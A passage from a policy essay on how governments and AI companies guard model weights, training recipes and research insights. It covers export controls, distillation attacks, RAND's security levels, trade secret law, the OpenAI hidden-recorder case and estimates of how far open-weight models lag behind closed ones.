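so the limit allows about 760 such chips. At 25% utilisation, they would take about a year to complete the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP run and nearly 17 years to complete one of 10²⁶.

It isn't clear that BIS has the legal power to restrict remote access to advanced AI chips. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. BIS had also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes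 as a sign of disagreement within the government.

Part of the rule should make it harder for someone who steals a good chip design to get the chips made. Foundries must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise, and they now have fewer ways to show it if BIS has not approved or authorised the chip's designer.

### Why recipes have no threshold

BIS could measure weights by counting the operations in the training run that produced them. A recipe has no equally good measure. Length is a poor one because a few lines can be more valuable than a long manual. The compute spent on discovering the recipe is also a poor measure. The transformer took much less compute to discover than DeepSeek's more efficient form of attention, yet it was a far bigger advance.

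The compute that a recipe saves would be the best measure of whether to control it, but the saving varies with the recipient, as it did for Chinchilla scaling. An exporter would therefore need to know its customer's compute budget, now and perhaps for several years ahead, to tell whether it needed a licence.

Officials could instead control a recipe through the model it produces, by restricting any technology "required" to develop a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Export lists already do something similar for chips. But the regulations define required technology as the part that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. A recipe has dozens of ingredients, many of which work just as well in small models. The developer would need ablations to identify the responsible ones, and a full-size ablation can cost as much as the final run.

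An entry could also name a technique. That would suit a discovery such as the transformer, but officials would have to know about it before it became public, and competitors could learn from the entry that the technique was worth copying.

### A recipe posted online

American export rules apply even to information that never leaves the country. If a company in California explains controlled technology to a foreign national there, or lets that person read the documents, the rules treat this as an export to the person's country, called a deemed export. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose. The rules do not apply to published information, which means anything the public can obtain without restrictions on passing it on, and posting information on a public website is enough to publish it.

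The table below shows how those rules apply to a training recipe. The middle column shows how they would apply if the export list had an entry for the recipe, and the last column shows the more likely case, in which no entry covers it.

| What happens to the recipe | With a list entry | Without a list entry |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese engineer on a work visa reads it at the company's American office | A deemed export to China, which may need a licence | Usually no licence |
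| The company emails it to a partner in China | An export, which may need a licence | Usually no licence |
| The company gives it to approved researchers, who may not pass it on | Still controlled, so foreign researchers may need a licence | Usually no licence |
| The company posts it for anyone to read | Not controlled | Not controlled |

The last column includes the word "usually" because the rules also restrict some recipients and uses. The most important of these restrictions is the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign organisations that companies generally can't supply without a licence. If the partner in China is on it, emailing the recipe can require a licence even though no control list entry names recipes.

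Adding recipes to the control list would burden the developers it was meant to protect. The leading American laboratories employ many foreign nationals, and would have to obtain licences for some of their own engineers or keep them away from the work. Biden's definition of a critical technical artifact avoids this problem because it covers information held by "someone other than the model developer". Biden also called letting more skilled foreigners work in American AI a national security priority.

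The last row looks odd if the aim is to stop foreign companies from saving money, because a developer may need a licence to send controlled technology to one Chinese company but not to publish it for all of them. For a government that wants to keep a dangerous ability out of reach, publication is the worst outcome, and these rules do not prevent it.

The LLaMA leak shows how quickly an artifact can move between the last two rows. An employee who posts a recipe without permission could face a lawsuit or prosecution over trade secrets, but the company can't make the recipe secret again.

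### Lists of technologies

When a government publishes a list of controlled technologies, companies can know in advance what they can't freely send abroad. China's list is the *Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export*. Nobody may export a prohibited technology. To export a restricted one, the owner needs a licence and must get preliminary approval before negotiating the substance of a sale.

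In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added technology for recommending content to individuals based on data about them to its list of export-controlled technologies. The entry has no threshold for size or performance. It gave the government a veto over the transfer of TikTok's recommendation algorithm, the part of the business that a buyer would most want. When ByteDance moved the American business into a joint venture in January 2026, it licensed the algorithm to the venture, which became responsible for retraining it on American users' data.

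China's Commerce Ministry considered the same kind of restriction when Meta agreed to buy Manus, a developer of AI agents, in December 2025. Manus's founders had started their business in China and then moved it to Singapore. In January 2026 the ministry said it would examine whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on export control, technology exports and overseas investment.

Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Claude. A compute threshold for weights would therefore have missed most of what Meta was buying, which was software, methods and a team. China's catalogue could cover such a technique only if officials found an entry that fit it. They would also have to decide when the export took place, since the founders had taken their knowledge abroad before Meta made its offer.

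China revised the catalogue in 2023 and again in July 2025, when it added technology for making battery cathodes. A government can use revisions to respond to a particular sale, as China did with TikTok, which makes the list less predictable than it looks.

South Korea's list of national core technologies often uses numerical thresholds. One entry covers the design and manufacture of DRAM at 30 nanometres or below, which includes Samsung's 18-nanometre process. A company that developed a listed technology with government money needs approval to export it, and others must report the export in advance. Prosecutors have to show that a Samsung process is on the list and that somebody unlawfully took it, but not that it would substantially lower a Chinese company's costs. Since July 2025, courts have been able to fine people up to 6.5 billion won for leaking a national core technology abroad.

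The numbers can also become outdated. 30-nanometre-class DRAM was new in about 2010, but the entry covers it just as it covers today's most advanced processes. A strict list can therefore protect technology that saves a competent foreign company very little.

Taiwan published its first list of 22 national core key technologies in December 2023 and later extended it to 32. The list covers chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres or below, along with important materials and equipment. Prosecutors relied on it when they charged Chen Li-ming over TSMC's 2-nanometre process. The older 14-nanometre process that investigators found in Tokyo Electron's cloud storage is at the list's limit and would also qualify.

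Japan uses its list of sensitive fields to control publication as well as exports. Since May 2024 its government has been able to keep patent applications secret if they fall within one of 25 listed fields and publishing them could harm national security. Japan also has a conventional export control list, and since the end of 2024 it has required companies to give notice before they transfer certain other manufacturing technologies abroad.

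The European Union keeps a common list of dual-use items, meaning goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. A revision that took effect in November 2025 added some advanced computing chips and chip-making equipment. Separately, in 2023 the European Commission recommended that member states assess the risks in ten areas of critical technology, starting with four, including AI and advanced semiconductors. Officials can use a category as broad as "AI" to decide where to look for risks, but an exporter couldn't use it to decide whether a particular file needs a licence.

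Control lists seem to work better for chips than for AI models, because engineers can describe a manufacturing process by a measurable feature. Lists can also let governments act quickly once a case begins. But somebody has to name the technology beforehand, and a training technique may stay valuable for only a few months.

### From artifacts to distillation attacks

NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". Its public text doesn't use the term critical technical artifact. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House complained that NSM-25 had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and made the armed forces depend on single suppliers. Neither complaint concerns such artifacts. The term may have disappeared because the drafters had other priorities, not because anyone had tried the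 definition and found that it failed.

Nguyen and Horowitz, both former officials, assess the new memorandum separately in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Horowitz sees "more continuity than change" in policy for the national security agencies. That seems right for the general aim of protecting American AI, but how the government identifies what to protect did change.

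NSPM-11 gave the heads of the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence community and the National Security Agency 120 days to form voluntary partnerships with companies to help secure the most advanced American AI technologies, "including from malicious distillation attacks". The memorandum's suggestions for the agencies include sharing intelligence about threats, helping to vet staff and carrying out joint security research.

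A distillation attack is a kind of behaviour rather than a kind of information, as a CTA is. Focusing on behaviour suits model outputs, because developers sell them to millions of people. A thousand answers to mathematics questions aren't sensitive in themselves, but developers object when a rival uses false accounts to collect them and train on them. Officials also couldn't easily set a threshold by volume, since the s1K-1.1 model made large gains from only 1,000 examples.

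The new approach gives less guidance about everything else. NSPM-11 doesn't define a malicious distillation attack or say which technologies count as the most advanced. It defines an "AI technology stack" that includes chips, cloud services, data pipelines, models and applications, but doesn't rank these by how much a rival would save by obtaining them. The rescinded memorandum is more useful for deciding whether to guard a weight file or a training recipe first.

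NSPM-11 also doesn't replace Biden's order that CFIUS consider access to training secrets. The Committee can still do so under its general powers, but the public text no longer requires it. Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days, so agencies may use a definition that outsiders can't see. The agencies' deadline for the partnerships was 3 October 2026, and there doesn't seem to be a public account of what they agreed or with whom.

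### Official responses to distillation

The White House had addressed distillation before it replaced NSM-25. On 23 April 2026 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent agency heads a memorandum called NSTM-4. It accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) to extract abilities from American models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). Kratsios acknowledged that the copies don't match the originals' full abilities, as Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports.

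Kratsios promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. He imposed no penalty. The NSA, CISA and FBI fulfilled the promise to share information in September, when they issued an advisory that named six Chinese companies.

American officials also raised the matter with other governments, including China's. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In July, Commerce Department officials complained to Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters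 investigation. Reuters also found documents showing that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, so China has little reason to restrict it.

Congress has considered going further. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) sets out how it would work:

- Within 180 days, the executive branch would identify the organisations that had extracted abilities from American models, and the networks that supplied them with fraudulent accounts.
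- It would publish a list of the attackers, report to Congress and update its findings every year for three years.
- A committee of officials would then vote on whether to add each organisation to the Entity List.
- The president could also freeze an organisation's American assets, but wouldn't have to.

The most useful part of the bill may be the investigation, which would require the government to examine what role distillation plays in how each company develops its models. A Just Security article supports sanctions but acknowledges that the public record doesn't yet show what that role is for any particular company.

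In March, the same author had proposed a sequence of penalties in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The first would be to add the companies to the Entity List, because BIS needs only "reasonable cause", based on specific facts, to believe that an organisation is acting against American security or foreign policy interests. If the companies continued, the president would declare a national emergency, stop American cloud providers from renting them compute for training, and sanction the people involved. The last step would be to freeze the companies' assets and block their dealings with Americans.

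Criminal law is harder to use. Just Security notes that courts haven't settled whether a large collection of model outputs can be a trade secret. A charge of unauthorised computer access might fit better, since the accused companies allegedly used false accounts. But the United States would have trouble enforcing any charge against people in China.

Z.AI's case suggests that the Entity List alone wouldn't stop distillation. BIS listed the company, then known as Zhipu AI, in January 2025 for allegedly helping China's armed forces. In September 2026, the American agencies accused it of taking billions of tokens from models released after the listing. One reason may be that querying a model isn't an export, as Kevin Wolf has pointed out, and false accounts are another. A listing can make chips harder to buy, which might deter companies not yet on the list, but it doesn't block a listed company's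 access to a chatbot.

Sanctions would also burden the United States. Cloud providers would have to screen customers more carefully, and freezing a Chinese laboratory's assets could create legal problems for American companies that build products on its open-weight models. According to Just Security, China's most serious response would be to restrict exports of critical minerals, for which the United States has few substitutes.

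Other bills use different tests. The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced on 22 October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) agree with industry on a definition of distillation attacks and publish voluntary standards for preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. This is a sensible task, but the White House and three security agencies have already used the term, or one close to it, to accuse companies.

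Senate bill S. 5601 would select companies by size. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100m if they had spent at least $1bn on AI research over three years or used a model from a company that had. They would have to report how they prevent the theft of models and weights, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). A spending threshold is easy to check, and the government doesn't have to value each artifact. However, the bill would not cover a small company with one excellent training technique and no large contract.

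None of these bills seems to have become law by late November 2026. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had not added any Chinese developer of open-weight models to the Entity List over distillation. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass the Model Theft Act.

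Its supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that by 23 November the negotiations over that bill included a proposed Senate ban on exporting some powerful chips to China, but the version the House had passed contained nothing comparable. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

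## How companies and governments guard the artifacts

Stopping an employee from copying a file is mostly the job of the company that owns it, since export controls and sanctions can't do it. How hard this is depends on the artifact's form.

A model's weights are one very large file, so a developer can keep them on a limited set of servers, give few people access and record every use. The file's size also makes it slow to steal. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes. If the servers can send out only 10 megabytes a second, copying the file takes more than two days, and somebody may notice. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing traffic for this reason when it tightened its security in May 2025. Such limits do little to protect a 100-kilobyte description of the training recipe, which the same connection could send in a hundredth of a second.

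Insights are also scattered across code on developers' hard drives, documents, chat messages, slides for executives and people's memories, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of its AI designs, according to *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. The intruder reportedly never reached the systems where OpenAI built its models, so strong protection for the weights would not have prevented the leak.

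### RAND's 44 routes

RAND has published a security framework for each kind of artifact. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, came out in 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, including Nevo, extended its framework to insights in July 2026.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by worksheet, and held eight longer interviews. The experts judged which attacks were feasible for which attackers, and which defences would work. The researchers converted these yes-or-no answers into scores out of five, then compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to find levels of security that were too weak or stricter than necessary.

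The resulting catalogue lists 44 routes by which an insight could leak, in nine categories. These range from software flaws and stolen passwords to spies, compromised suppliers and physical break-ins. The 2024 framework already contained 38 of the routes. The six new ones mostly reflect people's ability to see, hear and repeat an insight. They include surveillance, former employees, and outsiders who draw information out of staff in conversation.

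The experts thought even amateurs could use several of the routes, because these depend on the defender's mistakes, such as a badly configured system or careless handling of departing employees. They worried most about people, since an employee can accidentally reveal a secret in a conference talk or casual conversation, which a firewall can't prevent.

### Five attackers and five levels

Both frameworks define five types of attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and match each type to a security level. The last column lists some of the measures each level adds to protect insights.

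| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Monitoring of important computers and networks |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing, encrypted devices, staff training, exit procedures |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1m | Formal compartments, labelled documents, staff screening and monitoring, no personal devices for research |
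| 4 | Leading state-backed group | 100 people, a year, up to $10m | Isolated networks, two-person access, shielded and soundproof rooms, travel rules |
| 5 | A top state's highest-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1bn | Separate staff for the top compartments, no remote work, security clearances, living quarters on site |

An insider has far less money than a crime syndicate but already has access. Nevo and colleagues group the two because defending against either takes a similar investment, though not always the same measures.

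The levels are cumulative, but the assurances are weaker at higher levels. A level 1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" priority operations by the most capable states.

Levels 1 and 2 cost little and resemble ordinary good practice. Level 3 starts to hinder research, although defence contractors already work under similar rules. At level 4, a company has to enforce its rules at the most sensitive points with hardware instead of ordinary software, and replace that hardware often. At level 5, it does its most sensitive work in isolated buildings and makes no exceptions, even when staff need to fix a failed system quickly.

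Some of these measures, such as constructing an accredited building or vetting hundreds of people, take years, so a company can't put them in place soon after a discovery. By the time a level 5 facility opens, many of the insights that prompted the company to build it may be public. The investment therefore makes most sense for a company that expects to keep making valuable discoveries.

Each insight level also includes the measures of the matching weight level, partly because weights reveal some of the methods behind them. A company could therefore choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, but not the other way round.

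The frameworks differ most in which protections a company can easily adopt. Level 2 of the 2024 framework already requires developers to keep weights on servers and never on laptops, which rules out whole categories of attack. Insights can't be confined this way because researchers need to read, discuss and remember them. Nevo and colleagues could also examine five settings in which weights need protection, such as training and public access through an online service. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues dropped that approach because an insight can turn up in any setting.

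### Why compartments matter most

Compartmentalisation means dividing secret work into parts and giving people access only to the parts they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make it their main principle because a company can't keep every insight in one safe place, but it can limit how much can leak through any one person or computer.

Suppose a company has ten secrets and 200 researchers, and each researcher has a 0.5% chance of leaking everything they know in a given year. (These figures are invented.) If everyone knows everything, the chance that a particular secret leaks within the year is

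1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If the company splits the researchers into ten groups of 20, with one secret each, the chance falls to

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 10%.

The company should still expect about one leak a year, but each leak now exposes one secret instead of ten. The loss may be even smaller if the secrets are parts of a recipe that work best together.

At level 2, compartmentalization is an informal habit of sharing research only with the teams that need it. Level 3 adds written lists of who belongs to each compartment, separate confidentiality agreements and computer systems that enforce the lists. At level 4, encryption and the operating system keep the compartments apart, so even a privileged user in one can't read files in another. A foreign government's spy on the staff would then reach only one area of research. Level 5 bars anyone from belonging to two of the most sensitive compartments and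 gives different compartments separate suppliers, in case a state has compromised one supplier.

However, a company can't divide an idea that fits in one sentence. It can only limit how many people know it, and a technique used in every training run is useful to many people. Separating staff is particularly awkward in AI because researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas. The person who assembles the full recipe has to know most of it, which makes them an unusually good target.

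AI tools can also weaken the barriers. A coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase might reveal one team's work to another. Level 4 therefore bans coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems, while level 2 already restricts the use of secret insights as training data.

### How strong the evidence is

The framework rests on expert judgement rather than measured losses. Nobody seems to have compared companies at its different levels to see which lose fewer secrets. Such a study would be difficult because nothing goes missing when an idea is copied, and a company that sees a rival using its technique often can't tell whether the rival stole it or discovered it independently.

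Because the scores come from yes-or-no answers, a high score for an attack means that many experts thought it feasible, not that it would usually succeed. Among these experts, RAND lists four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in human spying, but only one AI researcher. That is a reasonable panel for judging how secrets get out, but a poor one for judging how much research a travel ban or a sealed building would prevent.

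The experts agreed on the basic measures and the danger from insiders, but disagreed about expensive physical protection. Most of those with intelligence backgrounds thought soundproofing and shielding were essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Both groups may be right about the attackers they know best.

Little is public about which levels the laboratories meet. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls protecting its weights, mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers. That sounds closest to RAND's level 3, but level 3 includes insiders, and Anthropic excluded the most sophisticated insiders from its claim. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends specific RAND levels for models with certain dangerous abilities, but this isn't a claim that the company meets them. There don't seem to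 be any public claims about insights yet. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers probably already do most of what levels 1 and 2 require, but they didn't inspect any developers.

A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint describes some of OpenAI's security practices. The company trains employees to be wary of strangers who befriend them, wipe whiteboards after meetings, leave clothes with the company's logo at the office and use privacy screens when working on public transport. Anthropic and Google give similar warnings about outsiders. RAND places staff training at level 2 and privacy screens at level 4, so a company can adopt a few measures from a strict level without reaching that level.

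The same article quotes a security consultant who thinks that for every spy a company catches, there are "half a dozen" more. He offered no data, and his firm sells security assessments.

### What trade secret law can do

If a leaked artifact is a trade secret, American federal law lets its owner sue for the owner's losses and the thief's gains. If the theft was wilful and malicious, a court can award up to twice that amount on top of the damages. A court can also order a rival to stop using the secret. Such an order is most valuable before the rival has trained a model with the stolen method or the secret has become public.

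Prosecutors can bring criminal charges too. Each count of trade secret theft carries a maximum of ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the Justice Department. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years and a $5m fine, but prosecutors must also prove a link to a foreign government, and a judge found that they had not done so in Linwei Ding's case.

In both kinds of case, the owner or the prosecutor must say exactly what the secret was. In Ding's case, the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* divided the material into seven categories. Chip documents are easier to specify than an idea that someone carried away in their head. These cases are also slow. Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, and the court sentenced him two and a half years later, by which time many training techniques would have lost their value.

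Trade secret law doesn't protect a company against a rival that independently discovers the same method or works it out from a lawfully obtained product. Nor does it cover an employee's general knowledge and skill. Engineers can't unlearn what they know when they change jobs, and if a company could own their skill, they could hardly work for anyone else in the field. Federal law therefore bars courts from stopping someone from taking a job merely because of what they know. California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, also refuses to enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor.

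The boundary between an engineer's skill and an employer's trade secrets can be hard to draw. Telling a harmless jump in the loss from a dangerous one is a skill, but an engineer who remembers the exact data mixture of an unreleased model may be taking a trade secret, even if they leave with no documents. Remembering only that a certain approach failed falls between the two. This knowledge can save a new employer millions, but the old employer would struggle to prove that it had any effect, because the new one never runs the experiment.

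So the law leaves most tacit knowledge free to move with the people who have it.

### Lawsuits between AI companies

Lawsuits by Elon Musk's company xAI have tested when hiring a rival's employees becomes theft. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files. A month later it sued OpenAI, accusing it of recruiting xAI staff to obtain the company's secrets. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the claims against OpenAI, finding that the complaint described what departing employees had done but included too little about OpenAI's own conduct. The judge allowed xAI to amend the claims.

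That ruling shows how hard it is to hold the company that benefits liable. Copied files can be good evidence against an employee, but a claim against the new employer also needs facts suggesting that it encouraged the copying, or knowingly received or used the material. The new employer usually holds the evidence of those facts, so the accuser may have to make a convincing case before a court will let it look for that evidence.

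Apple and OpenAI have also been in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential files to their new jobs, as Mint reported in October 2026. Departing employees may test a company's security more often than foreign spies do, but companies can also sue to discourage staff from leaving, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how much theft occurs.

### The recording device at OpenAI

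On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room at its San Francisco headquarters. Federal authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that he had worked at Meta before joining OpenAI in 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reports that security staff had found a second recorder on 5 October, in a bag with Alfozan's wallet and identity card.

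Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, but not with trade secret theft or espionage. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and stressed that the charge concerned only a law on recording. With this charge, prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone in the room revealed a trade secret or that Alfozan was working for a foreign government.

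OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Those are the artifacts a company can most easily track. In its statement, OpenAI didn't mention what people had said in the room, where executives discussed research and product plans.

The case has changed several times since the arrest:

- On 19 October Judge Alex Tse refused bail because he thought Alfozan might flee. Prosecutors had pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).
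- In mid-November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, as The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports.
- On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1m bond and said there was "no spy story" at that point. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer (Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*).
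- The next day, prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail, citing his communications with Saudi officials. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

The prosecutors' statements conflict less than they seem to. An engineer may have confidential material on a computer because the job requires it, and the press accounts don't explain how this material got there. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), from a small local outlet, adds that prosecutors think many of the recorded discussions may contain trade secrets and that they found AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content. That would suggest an organised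 effort to record meetings, but it doesn't show who, if anyone, was meant to receive the results.

If the allegations are true, they also show a mismatch in RAND's framework. It assigns insiders to level 3, but the new measures best suited to countering a hidden recorder, such as soundproof rooms and a ban on outside devices in secure research areas, appear only at level 4. Even that ban might not have applied to an executive conference room.

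### What governments can add

Companies can buy locks, software and guards, but some protection depends on the state. An intelligence agency may learn that a foreign service is targeting a particular laboratory, which the laboratory would have little chance of discovering itself. The warning is useful only if the agency can pass it on quickly, but the details are often classified. The Cipher Brief therefore proposed both secret briefings and unclassified warnings for AI developers, along with a lead agency for the industry and a centre for companies to share information about threats. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for such a centre.

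Governments also publish advice. In April 2024 the American NSA and partner agencies, including those of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued guidance on running AI systems securely that included a few recommendations on protecting weights. Such advice helps most at the lower levels, where the remaining weaknesses are often ordinary mistakes.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies aiming for level 4 or 5 would probably need to work directly with national security agencies, which have experience accrediting secure buildings, vetting staff and checking hardware for tampering. NSPM-11's voluntary partnerships could provide some of this help, but the public text doesn't commit the government to helping build and run a level 5 facility, which would cost much more than sharing warnings.

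Vetting could be the hardest part to extend to AI laboratories. American security clearances generally require citizenship, so a laboratory that limited its best insights to people with clearances would exclude its foreign researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for an equivalent check instead, but such a check would have to cover a person's finances, family and contacts abroad, which a private employer has little power to investigate.

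## The case for secrecy and the objections to it

Protecting an artifact costs money, slows research and makes hiring harder. The argument for doing it anyway rests on five premises:

1. The artifact would save a rival a large cost.
2. The rival would not soon discover it or read about it in public.
3. The rival can use it.
4. Protection works well enough to delay the transfer.
5. The delay is worth more than the protection costs.

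All five are matters of degree, so a company could in principle multiply them together:

benefit = fall in the chance of a leak × chance the rival can use the artifact × months until the rival would have it anyway × harm per month

In an example with invented figures, better security cuts the chance of a leak from 60% to 10%. A rival that got the artifact would have an 80% chance of making it work, and would otherwise need six months to find it. Each month of lead lost costs the owner $20m. The expected benefit of the security is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 × 6 × $20m = $48m. If the security also makes a $1bn research programme 5% less productive, it costs $50m, and the company roughly breaks even. If the rival would have needed only three months, the company loses money. But if the same measures protect ten such secrets, the benefit far exceeds the cost.

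### How much a rival saves

The savings are clearly large for weights but less certain for methods, where 18 months of secrets might help a rival about as much as slightly more than doubling its compute. Mertens and colleagues found that, after adjusting for release dates, a developer's models at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times as efficiently as its models at the 10th. Some of that gap reflects specialisation, but it also suggests that having a company's secrets doesn't guarantee an efficient model.

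They also found that compute's share of the best model's performance rose from 77% to 88% over the period they studied. If growth in compute slows, they expect frontier progress to depend more on better methods, which would make stolen methods more valuable.

### How long an advantage lasts

Outsiders can't see when a rival learns a secret, so they usually measure how far behind its models are instead. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

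The four-month figure depends on a generous test. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

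Epoch AI also warns that developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a much longer lag on tests whose questions aren't public. Part of that difference may be spurious, because people who run these tests often use outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve open-weight models badly.

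| Comparison | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| The same, on public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models* | 4 to 6 months |
| The same, on private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models* | 8 to 10 months |
| The same, in cybersecurity, October 2026 | Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | 6 to 7 months |
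| Chinese and American models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

Others describe the gap between American and Chinese models as almost gone. Stanford's 2026 AI Index calls it "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero Stanford report shows* (2026). In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri cites an earlier edition, in which the American lead on one popular ranking shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% in 13 months. These figures measure scores, not time, so they are compatible with a lag of several months. A gap in scores also shrinks when a test becomes too easy for all the models. Abiri's most dramatic example, a fall from 17.5 points to 0.3, comes from MMLU, an old test on which the best models were already near the maximum.

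It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that "the moat is shrinking". *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. But that analysis predates a strong summer for open-weight models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in August that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic its money.

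The training method behind reasoning models is the best-known case of a secret that didn't last. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and R1 passed several of the same benchmark thresholds 4.3 months later. Moonshot AI announced its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1, and had also trained it by rewarding correct final answers. By contrast, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. Fast replication has also happened outside chatbots. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

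In each of these cases, the followers knew that the result was possible. OpenAI must also have had its method for some time before September 2024, so the secret lasted longer than 4.3 months.

Some important techniques were never American secrets. DeepSeek published GRPO and the form of attention that makes inference cheaper, and American companies could copy both. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that a decade earlier, researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing introduced residual networks, which made much deeper models trainable. A company may therefore spend heavily to guard a technique that a competitor is about to publish.

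### Why a short lag doesn't prove that secrets are short-lived

A rival can stay four months behind forever without learning the leader's secret. Suppose two companies have the same chips, but one has a secret method that makes its compute go 2.3 times as far. If compute grows fivefold a year and shared methods improve threefold, the effective compute of both companies grows 15-fold a year. The follower reaches the leader's current level after

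log 2.3 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.31 years,

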